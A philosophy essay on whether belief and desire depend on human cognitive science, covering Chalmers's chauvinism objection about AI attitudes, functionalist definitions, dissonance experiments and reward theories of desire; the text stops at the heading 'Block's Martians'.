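# Does what belief is depend on human cognitive science? The chauvinism objection and AI systems

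## Belief, functional definitions and the ways an account can depend on humans

People explain one another's conduct by what they believe and want. For example, someone might take an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. Philosophers call states like these propositional attitudes. Psychosemantics, a term from the title of a 1987 book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is the theory of what such states represent and what makes it true that a creature has them. Almost everything we know about belief and desire comes from the human case. This raises the question of whether a machine, or a creature with a very different mind, could believe things in the same sense, or whether believing is partly a matter of having a mind that works like a human one.

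The philosopher David Chalmers briefly raises the worry about chauvinism near the end of *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how to read an AI system's attitudes off its inner workings. He wants what he calls a thought log, a running list of the system's goals and judgements. One entry might record the goal of winning this game of chess, and another the judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win it. In principle, one could produce the log by combining full knowledge of the system's computations and surroundings with a complete theory of what it takes to have a given attitude, but nobody has such a theory. Chalmers says that if psychosemantics is "deeply empirical", so that what it is to believe something depends on undiscovered facts of human cognitive science, then a Martian or an AI system that seems to believe things may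 not believe them. He calls that understanding of belief chauvinistic, or human-centred.

Chalmers gives two replies. He thinks that words like "belief" are less chauvinistic in their application than the objection supposes. If he is wrong about the words, theorists can still engineer attitudes that resemble belief and desire but leave out the details of the human case, so that AI systems can have them as fully as people do. (In a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he uses a similar notion, the quasi-belief.) The two replies need different support, because the first is about what an existing word covers and the second requires no view about that word. Chalmers states the first as a view, without arguing for it. The doubt about the second is that the new attitudes may not explain as much as the old ones did.

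It is not obvious, though, how an undiscovered fact about human cognition could get into the nature of belief in the first place.

### What an attitude is, and what gives it its content

A proposition is, roughly, what a sentence expresses: "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are two sentences and one proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Somebody else might fear it, or doubt it, or believe it, and the proposition would be the same each time. Belief in the philosophers' sense is a humble thing that requires no reflection. Most adults believe that they have heads, and rarely consider the matter. Chalmers adds that he believes Paris to be the capital of France even when he is asleep. (In a neural network, he suggests, a standing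 belief of this kind would sit in the weights, and a passing judgement in the activations of the moment.)

An account of any attitude has to explain both why the state is about a particular proposition and why it is, say, a belief rather than a wish. Getting the second wrong can be as bad as getting the first wrong. Chalmers gives the example of an AI system that represents a war. It matters greatly whether the system believes that the war has broken out or has the war as a goal.

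Chalmers divides psychosemantics into two branches, on the model of the study of language. One covers what mental states represent, and the other covers why they represent it. In language, "+" means addition, and it does so in virtue of how a community uses the sign. Similarly, a certain type of neuron might represent edges, and it might do so in virtue of causal connections between the neuron and edges. The argument over chauvinism belongs to the second branch.

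Most theories of what gives a state its content appeal to information, use or both. Information depends on what causes the state. A neuron that fires when edges of a certain orientation are present, and that did so in the environment where the organism evolved, carries information about those edges and so represents them. Use is a matter of the state's effects. If amplifying the activity of one unit in a neural network makes the system talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough by itself. Information explains perceptual content well but does poorly with concepts such as democracy or addition. Use explains abstract concepts better but often leaves open which of several things a state represents.

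Neither ingredient is specific to humans, since a unit in an artificial network can correlate with cats and steer behaviour towards them as well as a neuron can. So if the nature of belief depends on human psychology, it more likely does so through the other half of the attitude, which is what makes the state a belief. The standard tool for that half is the functional definition.

### Making a definition out of a theory

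Functionalism is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is its causal role, not what it is made of. This view is hard to apply to belief because no single belief has a typical effect on behaviour. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), Gene believes that it is going to rain but does not take an umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain. The effect of a belief on behaviour depends on what the person wants, and the effect of a desire depends on what the person believes, so any definition of one seems to need the other.

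The solution is to define both at once. David Lewis explained the method in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) with a detective story. A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room of a country house and reconstructs the crime. He says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room and gave him the lead pipe, and so on. The listeners can follow the story without being told who X, Y and Z are, because it gives each letter a role, and the letter names whoever fills that role. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have learned who X, Y and Z are. The detective could have told the same story by beginning with "There are three people such that..." Replacing a theory's new names with variables and putting "there are" in front produces what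 logicians call the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey.

Lewis's proposal was to treat "belief", "desire" and "pain" like the detective's letters, with a theory of the mind as the story. A real theory would be very long. This toy version has four laws:

1. Perceiving that p tends to cause believing that p.
2. Believing that p, together with believing that if p then q, tends to cause believing that q.
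3. Desiring that q, together with believing that doing a brings q about, tends to cause doing a.
4. Evidence against something one believes tends to cause discomfort and rationalisation.

Laws 1 to 3 are simplified forms of causal relations that philosophers have often seen as characteristic of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject. The entry also lists a link between belief and sincere assertion, which the toy theory leaves out. Law 4, by contrast, stands for whatever psychologists can learn about human belief only in the laboratory, and not by asking people what they mean by the word "belief".

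A man who sees rain on the window comes to believe, by law 1, that it is raining. He already believes that if it is raining, the washing is getting wet, so by law 2 he comes to believe that the washing is getting wet. He wants it dry and believes that fetching it in will help, so by law 3 he fetches it in. Law 4 applies afterwards if he has been telling everyone that the summer would be dry. The wet washing makes him uneasy, and he decides that a shower doesn't count against his prediction.

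Now for the definition. Start with the first three laws, and replace "believing" by a variable R and "desiring" by a variable S, both standing for relations between a creature and a proposition. The result is:

> A creature believes that it is raining if and only if there are two relations, R and S, such that (1) perceiving that p tends to cause the creature to stand in R to p; (2) standing in R to p and to "if p then q" tends to cause it to stand in R to q; (3) standing in S to q, and in R to "doing a brings q about", tends to cause it to do a; and the creature stands in R to the proposition that it is raining.

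Replacing R with S in the last clause gives a definition of desire. Neither definition uses the words "belief" or "desire", so the circularity is gone. The definitions describe a causal structure that connects what the creature senses to what it does. "Perceiving" is also a mental word, so a full version would replace it with a description of stimuli, or give it a variable and some laws of its own. The formula doesn't restrict what R and S are made of. In humans they are presumably neural, but in a robot they could be patterns of charge on a chip.

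Two of Lewis's refinements matter for what follows. The first explains how three laws containing the variables p and q can cover every belief. There are as many things to believe as there are propositions, so a theory with a separate law for each would never end. Lewis instead treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers.

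The other refinement allows for mistakes. Suppose the detective should have said 11:37 where he said 11:17. His story is then strictly true of nobody, but it would be silly to conclude that X, Y and Z do not exist. Lewis holds that the names refer to whoever comes nearest to filling the roles, provided that they come near enough and nobody else comes equally near. For psychology, he suggests allowing for error from the start by requiring only that *most* of the laws hold. In the case of laws 1 to 3, a creature would qualify if it satisfied at least two.

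### Common sense or the laboratory

Analytic functionalists include in the story only laws about the mind that ordinary people already know, at least tacitly. In the toy theory, these are laws 1 to 3. Lewis wanted the laws to be platitudes that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. He reasoned that the meanings of words are common knowledge, so the laws that give mental words their meaning should be too.

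Psychofunctionalists use the same method but take the defining role from scientific psychology, and so use all four laws. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block separates the two views by the theory they start from. An analytic functionalist (Block writes "Functionalist", with a capital) identifies a mental state with its role in a common-sense theory, and a psychofunctionalist identifies it with its role in a scientific one. Adding law 4 requires two more variables, one for discomfort and one for rationalisation. If the formula required only that contrary evidence tends to cause "discomfort", any reaction to that evidence would count, even a blinking light. So suppose that science also provides enough laws about discomfort and rationalisation themselves to rule out such cases.

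Whether law 4 excludes any creature also depends on how strictly the psychofunctionalist reads the list. On a tolerant reading like Lewis's, a creature that obeys laws 1 to 3 but not law 4 would still meet the definition, because it obeys most of the laws. The definition excludes it only if law 4 is required. The discussion below uses this strict reading.

The border between the two sets of laws can move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism points out that common sense absorbs science over time, and not always good science (some people once took Freud's theories for common sense). If everybody came to know law 4, it might become a platitude too, but the toy theory stipulates that it has not.

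For Chalmers's problem, the important difference between the two definitions is when they become available. Anyone who accepts the analytic definition already knows it, at least tacitly, and could check whether a Martian meets it through ordinary interaction. The psychofunctional definition depends on laws that have not yet been discovered, so nobody can yet tell whether the Martian meets it. This is how undiscovered facts about human cognition could be part of what belief is.

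The two definitions can already give different results for existing machines. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss "language agents", which wrap a language model in a larger program with a memory and a planner. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues described in 2023, which lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent recorded its observations in English, and the underlying model (GPT-3.5, since surpassed) drew up the agent's plans from those records and its stated goals. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting every resident and asking what activities they would like.

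Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that Lewis's kind of functionalism implies "more or less directly" that such agents can have beliefs and desires, because their designers built the records to work as folk psychology describes. In terms of the toy theory, observation leads to a stored sentence, and a stored sentence plus a stored goal leads to action. They add that a psychofunctionalist may refuse to grant the agents beliefs, given how much their internal constitution differs from that of humans. Both sides can agree on what the agents did in Smallville. However, the analytic verdict relies rather heavily on the designers' intentions. Laws 1 to 3 are about what tends to cause what, and a record designed to play the role of a belief may play it inconsistently.

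Block named two ways a theory of mental states can go wrong, and the names are still used. A theory is *chauvinist* if it implies that a creature lacks mental states it actually has, and *liberal* if it implies that a thing has mental states it actually lacks. To show how easily a thin definition becomes liberal, Block uses a toy theory of pain in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replacing "pain" and "worry" with variables gives a definition that a simple machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a tape-recorded "Ouch" could satisfy without feeling anything.

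Both definitions contain the words "in fact", so showing that a definition of belief excludes Martians isn't enough to show that it is chauvinist. The critic also needs a reason, beyond the rival definition, to think that Martians have beliefs.

### Four ways of depending on humans

"Belief depends on the human case" can mean several things, and some of them are harmless.

An account of belief may depend on humans only as its first source of evidence. Psychologists study belief in people because people are easy to find and can answer questionnaires. Similarly, astronomers learned much of what they know about stars from the Sun because it is close, but this doesn't imply that a star must be 150 million kilometres from Earth. A theory of belief that begins with humans may need correcting when other minds are found, but it doesn't exclude them.

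Humans may instead fix what the word "belief" refers to. Speakers learn "water" from samples in rivers and taps, and on a view that Hilary Putnam made famous, the word then applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples. A liquid on another planet that looked and tasted the same but differed chemically would not be water. Perhaps "belief" works like that, with human beliefs as the samples. Which creatures can have beliefs then depends on what unites the samples. A Martian can share it if it is the simple pattern of laws 1 to 3, but many Martians cannot if it is a pattern that includes law 4, or some type of neural state. A similar choice arises within functionalism. Lewis held that a mental term names whatever *occupies* the role, as "X" named Plum, and he allowed that the occupant might differ between species. Letting "belief" name only the human occupant would exclude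 every creature without neurons. Other functionalists identify belief with the role itself, which silicon can fill.

A third possibility is that humans supply the standard that ascribers apply. According to interpretationism, to believe something is to be best interpreted as believing it, given one's behaviour and circumstances. The interpreters we know of are human, and they rely on human ideas of what it is reasonable to think and do. A standard that comes from humans can still apply to other things, just as the foot, a unit named after a part of the body, can be used to measure planks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Rudolfo is easy to interpret, so on this view he believes that a field goal is worth three points, regardless of what is going on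 in his head. The view might, however, exclude a creature whose behaviour follows a pattern that humans could never make out. For Donald Davidson, one of the founders of interpretationism, an entity with beliefs is one that an interpreter could in principle make sense of from scratch. Human limitations restrict who can believe only if that interpreter has to be human.

Finally, an account may hold that a creature has beliefs only if its psychology obeys the laws that human psychology obeys. Psychofunctionalism has this consequence when the science it relies on is human psychology, and it then excludes every creature whose psychology does not obey those laws, however well the creature talks. Block argues that even if we could *recognise* a mind only when it was like ours, that would be no reason to think a creature must be like us to *have* one.

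It is also easy to mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, argues that if an AI has internal states functionally identical to human beliefs and desires, then it has beliefs and desires. This condition takes humans as the model but excludes no system, because it leaves open whether a system whose states are *not* functionally identical to ours has beliefs and desires too. Block likewise accepts that full psychological equivalence to humans is sufficient for the aspects of mind that psychology covers, but doubts that it is necessary for any of them. He tests whether it is necessary by imagining Martians who read our novels and go to our films but differ from us in underlying psychology.

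## The view that human cognitive science decides what belief and desire are

Philosophers who hold the human-centred view think that "belief" could work as "water" does on Putnam's view. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H2O. In the same way, people may have been talking about belief even though science has yet to find out what it is.

A footnote in Stephen Stich's chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983) contrasts the concept of a couch with the concept of a diamond. People's judgments about which pieces of furniture are couches are a good guide to what falls under their concept. Their judgments about which sparkling stones are diamonds are a much worse guide, because the concept of a diamond "points outside itself" to facts that they may not know. If the concept of belief is like that of a couch, a Martian who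 strikes everyone as a believer almost certainly is one, but if it is like that of a diamond, everyone could be wrong about him.

Hensel, in *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach*, sets out an argument for the diamond view that he traces to William Lycan and Stich. It began as a defence of belief against Paul Churchland, who thought that everyday psychology was so mistaken that science would one day drop its categories altogether. In outline:

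1. "Belief" is a natural-kind term, in everyday explanations of behaviour as well as scientific ones.
2. A theory can contain many false generalisations about a natural kind, and even get its key features wrong, while the term still picks out the things that belong to the kind.
3. Natural kinds are divisions in the causal structure of the world and do not depend on anyone's mind.
4. So "belief" probably refers to something, and beliefs are real.

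The second step matters most here, because if ordinary people can be wrong about the key features of belief, then platitudes about inference and action only help to locate the samples and do not define belief. A creature could then satisfy every platitude and still lack beliefs, just as cubic zirconia can look like diamond without being diamond. A state that violates some of the platitudes could also turn out to be a belief.

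On this view, scientists can investigate what belief is. Suppose someone believes that there are eight planets. Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that believing something means matching a profile of dispositions to act and feel, says there is no neat answer to whether she also believes that there are fewer than 127. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think experiments could answer the question. If she has stored the first proposition and has to infer the second, she will take longer to judge that the second is true, other things being equal. Scientists might also discover that people hold beliefs they sincerely deny, or that "belief" covers two different kinds of state, as "jade" turned out to cover two minerals.

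The comparison with water has a weak point. Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, quotes Krzysztof Posłajko's observation that if causal roles define psychological kinds, their instances need not share a hidden structure. A psychofunctionalist can accept this, because she expects science to find hidden laws, not a hidden substance. She can also use a looser notion of a natural kind. For Richard Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together. Muhammad Ali Khalidi doesn't require a mechanism, only that the category support robust generalisations. By that standard, the case for belief as a natural kind depends on whether there are surprising generalisations about it.

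### Beliefs as stored sentences

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue mainly against Schwitzgebel's account of belief. On their own theory, a belief is a relation between a person and a structured mental representation. A set of laws about how people acquire, store and change their beliefs makes this relation one of *believing* rather than hoping or wanting.

A structured representation has parts, as a sentence has words. The thought that tigers have stripes and the thought that tigers are orange share a part that stands for tigers, which is why both are about the same animals. Jerry Fodor called such a system of sentence-like representations a language of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this system to a spreadsheet program. Keystrokes cause the computer to form an internal sentence meaning "numerical value 4 in cell A1". Because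 a rule sets column B to twice column A, the computer then forms another, meaning "numerical value 8 in cell B1".

The same mental sentence can serve in different attitudes, since whatever a person can believe she can also doubt or hope. Philosophers often picture a belief as a sentence in a "belief box" and a desire as a sentence in a "desire box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dislike this picture because it suggests that all of a person's beliefs sit together in one place. They think that people keep beliefs in separate stores, which may contradict one another. David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street and a nearby railway were parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. The contradiction could survive if he kept these beliefs in different stores and never brought them together.

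### Causes and playing cards

Their first argument is about causation. A glass does not break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. Similarly, a disposition to fetch an umbrella causes nothing until some event sets it off, such as the activation of a mental representation. A dispositionalist could reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. If that is a neural state, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that nobody has found a type of neural state that goes with believing a given proposition. The belief would be an enormous list of alternative neural states, and it would be hard to see how it could have reliable effects. If the underlying cause is a psychological state, the obvious candidate is a mental representation, and the dispositionalist has conceded the argument.

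Schwitzgebel could instead deny that beliefs cause anything. But he accepts that beliefs serve as premises in inferences, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take inference to be a causal process, as in law 2 of the toy theory, where two beliefs cause a third.

The argument also relies on a principle they state openly, that the nature of belief is whatever figures in the best explanation of the generalisations about it. A dispositionalist might grant that representations cause everything human believers do and still deny that believing *consists* in having them, just as springs drive many clocks but a clock doesn't need a spring. The principle is reasonable if belief is a natural kind like water, but not if belief is more like a clock, so the causal argument can't replace the natural-kind argument.

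The next argument starts from an experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack of cards are much faster, and make fewer mistakes, than people asked to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts, though both piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the sorter's belief about the task. Anyone who turns over a spade will probably recognise it as a spade, which is already a match for a sorter looking for spades and clubs. The other sorter must first translate "spade" into "non-diamond and non-heart", and this takes time. A dispositionalist could add slowness to the profile of the second belief, but would then have to explain why it belongs there and not in the profile of the first.

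They find more evidence of form in a study of inference by Reverberi and colleagues (2012). Participants saw a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", followed by a 3 that appeared too briefly for them to notice. They then responded more readily to an 8. A hidden 8 did not make them respond more readily to a 3. This suggests that people unconsciously apply a rule to the form of the sentence, since an association between the two numbers would presumably work in both directions.

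It does not follow that all belief has the form of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view on which the representations behind belief are like maps. The parts of a map can also be rearranged, so a map that can show the river north of the mountain can show the mountain north of the river. Moving the mountain automatically changes its distance from everything else, whereas someone who changes one sentence has to work out the consequences for the others. I think the card experiment favours sentences because a map has no obvious way to mark a card as a non-heart.

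So far, though, nothing in the theory is peculiar to humans. A Martian or a computer program could have sentence-like representations, and could even take longer to process negations. The causal argument and the card experiment support a *deep* account of belief, on which belief depends on inner architecture, but a deep account need not be human-centred. This theory's use of laws drawn from human psychology, however, could make it human-centred.

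### The one-dollar lie

Earlier psychofunctionalists had few such laws. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the only one anybody seemed to propose was the practical syllogism, roughly the principle that people do what they believe will get them what they want. Both writers call this a historical accident. Ned Block and Fodor, the philosophers most associated with psychofunctionalism, worked closely with cognitive psychology and mostly overlooked social psychology, where the relevant discoveries were.

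Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main example is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Law 4 in the toy theory is a simplified form of it. On Festinger's theory, evidence against a belief causes discomfort, which the believer is motivated to get rid of. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that she will usually do so in the easiest way, which may not be the most rational.

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested a surprising prediction of the theory. Suppose that someone says the opposite of what he thinks. Let D stand for the sum of everything that conflicts with his having said it, and C for the sum of everything that fits with it, such as a payment for saying it. The theory makes the total dissonance depend on

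> D / (D + C).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that D is 6. If a small payment makes C 2, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. If a large payment makes C 18, the ratio falls to 6/24, or 0.25. A person can reduce the dissonance by changing his private opinion to match what he said, so people who are paid less should change their minds more.

Seventy-one male students at Stanford took part. Each spent half an hour putting 12 spools on a tray, emptying it and filling it again, and another half hour giving quarter turns to 48 square pegs. The experimenter then told the student, falsely, that the study was about how expectations affect performance, that an assistant usually told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were, and that the assistant could not come that day. The experimenter offered the student one dollar (twenty in another group) to take the assistant's place. The next participant was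 an undergraduate working for the experimenters. When the student praised the tasks, she said that a friend had found them boring, and most students assured her that they were very interesting. Students in a control group did the tasks but did not lie about them.

Afterwards an interviewer, who did not know which group the student was in, asked about the experience. The students thought that the interview was part of a separate survey by the psychology department. These are the average ratings from Festinger and Carlsmith, on scales from −5 to +5, with 20 students in each group:

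| Group | How enjoyable the tasks were | Desire to take part in a similar experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No lie | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Lie for $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Lie for $1 | +1.35 | +1.20 |

If the size of the payment made no difference, chance would produce a gap in enjoyment as large as the one between the two paid groups about 3% of the time. The gap on the other question was similar, but the answers varied more, so chance would produce one that large about 15% of the time.

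The experimenters secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters scored them without knowing how much each student had received. The students who received twenty dollars scored slightly higher on every measure, including persuasiveness. This counts against the explanation that the students who received one dollar tried harder and so talked themselves into believing what they said.

More worryingly, the experimenters discarded the data of 11 students, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group. Some had become suspicious, others had refused the job, and two in the one-dollar group had told the woman that the experiment was boring. If the students who refused or confessed disliked the tasks most, leaving them out would raise their group's average.

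Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the result to people's beliefs about themselves. Nearly everyone believes they are a good person. A student who lied for twenty dollars had a decent reason, but a student who lied for one dollar seems to have lied for nothing, which is what a bad person would do. The easiest way for that student to keep believing they are good is to decide that the tasks were fun, because then they didn't lie.

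However, they exaggerate how much the students disliked the tasks. They say that all the students detested the tasks before lying, and that those paid twenty dollars still thought them terrible afterward. Festinger and Carlsmith did not measure opinions before the lie. The control group's average rating was less than half a point below neutral, and the twenty-dollar group's was almost exactly neutral. Still, the argument needs only the difference in opinion between the two paid groups. It depends more on whether such effects replicate, which a multi-laboratory study examined in 2024, than on how boring the tasks were.

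Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find the same process elsewhere. When people rank music albums and then choose between two they ranked about equally, they later rank the chosen album higher and the rejected one lower. People with amnesia show the effect too, so it can't depend on consciously remembering the choice. The theory also makes sense of a detail in one of Schwitzgebel's examples. A mother insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, although she becomes suspicious when he comes home with red eyes. She is also harsh about a friend whose child smokes it. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's reading, she has two contradictory beliefs about her son, and judging her friend relieves the resulting discomfort.

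### The laws they propose, and who obeys them

At the end of their paper Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum list laws that help to define the believing relation:

- People acquire beliefs automatically, and cannot stop the process once it has begun.
- Evidence against a belief puts the believer into an unpleasant state that motivates her to act.
- She then changes her beliefs in ways that relieve that state.
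- A belief grows stronger over time if left alone.
- It grows stronger still if she repeatedly brings it to mind.
- The more often she activates it, the more easily she can access it.

The fourth law partly reflects what psychologists call the sleeper effect. Someone reads a claim in a newspaper she distrusts and rejects it at once, but over time she forgets where it came from and finds it more convincing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask why a disposition that she never exercised would grow stronger.

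A Martian might consider each claim before accepting it, calmly revise her opinions when she meets contrary evidence, and never become more confident just because time has passed or she has repeated something to herself. She would break the first five laws, yet she seems to be an excellent believer, and a better one than we are. If the laws are strict requirements, she believes nothing. She would also believe nothing under Lewis's more tolerant rule, that a state need obey only most of the laws, if these six were the whole list. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are writing about human belief and do not discuss such a creature or say how many of the laws a state must obey.

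They can answer anyone who finds it obvious that the Martian has beliefs. They concede that any scientifically respectable version of their view "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". But ordinary judgement already has trouble with a human case, the mother in Schwitzgebel's example, so there is little reason to trust it about Martians. I think this is the best argument for the human-centred view. It makes the fact that a Martian or an AI system *seems* to believe things much less persuasive, just as a jeweller need not be persuaded that a stone is a diamond because it looks like one.

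The argument would be stronger if it were clear which laws define belief and which merely describe it. Water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain, for example, but nobody defines water by that law. In the same paper, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that there is arguably no better candidate for a constitutive feature of belief than its readiness to combine with other beliefs in inference. The calm Martian's states have that feature, so perhaps dissonance is just something that happens to human believers.

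Hensel also complains that natural-kind theorists can drop any feature of belief that causes them trouble. J. Christopher Jenson argued in 2016 that the kind of belief cognitive science needs must have two features. A single representation must guide both what a person says and what she does, and her beliefs must mostly cohere. He thought it implausible that any inner state has both features, and concluded that science will probably discard belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can reply that both features belong to a false theory of belief rather than to belief itself. But Hensel says that if any feature can be dropped, nobody can tell which ones a defender of belief is committed to. Churchland could even accept all of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's findings and describe them as the discovery of something that replaces belief.

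There may also be no single state to discover. Zawidzki reports Posłajko's view that psychologists lack agreed criteria for detecting beliefs and use the category in so many ways that it may cover several kinds. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, thinks it is too early to conclude that it does. He examines a proposal to split belief into states available for inference in general and states cut off from it, and finds that the evidence suggests a spectrum. Zawidzki himself replies that belief supports good predictions in everyday life, for instance when detectives trick a suspect into giving himself away. That may be enough to make belief a natural kind, but it would not exclude Martians, because the same kind of prediction could work for them.

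### Desire and the reward system

For desire, the best-known theory of this sort is Timothy Schroeder's, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the three faces are desire's connections with action, pleasure and reward. Most philosophers had concentrated on the first two. What Schroeder calls the Standard Theory defines wanting something as being disposed to bring it about, and the Hedonic Theory defines it as being disposed to take pleasure in it. Schroeder argues that action and pleasure are normal *effects* of desire, and that its essence is reward.

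"Reward" here means what it means in experimental psychology, something that reinforces behaviour. Suppose a man wants his daughter to pass her driving test. When he hears that she has passed, his brain's reward system produces a signal that makes him a little more likely to repeat whatever led up to the news, such as checking his phone. On Schroeder's theory, for him to want her to pass is for the thought of her passing to tend to produce that signal. He would still want her to pass if he could do nothing to help her, or if depression had left him unable to enjoy the news.

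An example from Warren Quinn shows why someone might prefer the reward theory to the Standard Theory. Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, but not in order to hear anything. The Standard Theory implies that he wants the radios to be on. Many people would disagree and say that he has a strange compulsion. The reward theory avoids that implication, provided that a radio's being on is not a reward for him.

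Schroeder has called his method "natural kindism". He starts with the role ordinarily associated with desire, uses neuroscience to find what plays that role, and identifies desire with what he finds. The theory could hardly have come much earlier, because it depends on evidence that one brain system lies behind both the actions and the feelings associated with desire. Canadian Book Review Annual's review of *Three Faces of Desire* says that the book's central claim would have been "unthinkable not too many years ago". If Schroeder is right, people had desires long before anyone could have known what desire was.

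The theory allows creatures without brains like ours to have desires. In humans the reward system is the mesolimbic dopamine system, a set of pathways deep in the brain. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *In Praise of Desire*, a 2014 book by Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, that system *implements* reward in human beings and many other animals. A Martian could have desires if some green fluid in it did the same job. The theory does exclude creatures that pursue goals without learning from reward. A chess program that only searches for winning moves, and never learns, would have the goal of winning in Chalmers's sense but would not want to win.

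A theory of desire that depends on neuroscience can also be wrong because the neuroscience is wrong. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews warned readers to be very cautious about Schroeder's interpretations of an emerging science. Lauria and Deonna, introducing a collection of papers on desire, list the idea that the reward system is the key to understanding desire among the "dogmas" that deserve another look. More recently, *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on the Brains blog, distinguishes desires that involve feeling from goal states and criticizes many philosophers for conflating them. If that is right, "desire" may, like "jade", be one word for two different kinds of thing.

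### Accepting the label "chauvinism"

In *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), an abstract for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's meeting in Utrecht, Nicolas Porot addresses the charge of chauvinism more directly than most defenders of the human-centred view. He asks which animal species have beliefs, and does not discuss AI. He proposes two criteria: the animal must have mental representations, at least some of them with a language-like structure, and it must form, store and update those representations in ways similar to human belief. He thinks that several species meet both criteria and that belief is remarkably widespread. He expects no sharp line between species that have beliefs and species that lack them, because an animal could have some of the relevant features without the others.

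Porot says this approach is an example of what Block called chauvinism. It measures animal minds against the human mind, and it "rules out" states that work differently or obey different psychological laws, even if they intuitively look like propositional attitudes. He argues that human-like features are still a reasonable place to start, because belief is a natural kind and our best understanding of that kind comes from humans. He adds that researchers may have to describe the kind more broadly as they learn more about other minds.

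Much of this is a point about evidence. Porot says that the approach privileges human belief *epistemically*, that is, as a source of knowledge. As with astronomers and the Sun, that rules nothing out by itself. A state is ruled out only if someone treats the human laws as a test that every belief must pass, and if those laws are open to revision, a state that fails today might still turn out to be a belief. Porot may also concede too much in accepting the label. On Block's definition, accepting the charge in full would mean admitting that the theory is false. Porot needs to accept only that his criteria might turn out to be chauvinist.

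It is less clear how other animals could force a revision. If a state has to resemble human belief to count as a belief, then a state that doesn't resemble it looks like a non-belief rather than evidence that the criteria are too narrow. Researchers would need some other reason to group the two together. Suppose they found an animal whose inner states combined in inference and guided its actions as human beliefs do, but which showed no sign of dissonance. If one theory explained most of what both animals and humans did with these states, the researchers could reasonably conclude that dissonance had never been essential to belief. A natural-kind theorist ought to reason this way, but doing so gives a good deal of weight to the connections with inference and action that common sense already recognised.

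This may no longer be the view that Chalmers attacks. His objection conflates two ideas that Schroeder's theory separates: that what it is to want something depends on undiscovered science, and that it depends on something peculiar to humans. An account that accepts the first idea is "deeply empirical", but it is human-centred only if what science discovers is specific to humans. Porot's version leaves open whether it is. If researchers eventually find that the kind includes Martians, then the Martians had beliefs all along and the early criteria were wrong.

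But Chalmers objects only that, on such a view, Martians or AI systems that seem to have beliefs *may* not have them. Porot's version still has that consequence, because if future science settles what belief is, we can't guarantee now that the kind will be broad enough to include them.

Chalmers does think one psychological law is plausibly part of what belief and desire are, namely that a creature tends to do what it believes will bring about what it wants. He expects AI systems to obey some version of this law, but he denies that having attitudes requires a language of thought or an architecture built around belief and desire. Porot's first criterion requires at least some representations with language-like structure. A neural network that pursued its goals sensibly without any such representations could therefore pass Chalmers's test and fail Porot's, at least until someone had reason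 to revise what the kind includes.

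## The chauvinism objection

Functionalists were the first to raise the chauvinism objection, against the view that pain is a type of brain state. That view leaves out what Block calls "those poor brainless creatures who nonetheless have minds". In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block turned the objection on functionalists, arguing that if they take their definitions from human psychology, they also leave out creatures with minds. In *Liberalism, chauvinism, and the problem of missing qualia*, a set of teaching notes on Block's paper, Speaks (2018) calls this a version of the argument from multiple realizability, the idea that minds built in very different ways can share a type of mental state.

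### Block's Martians

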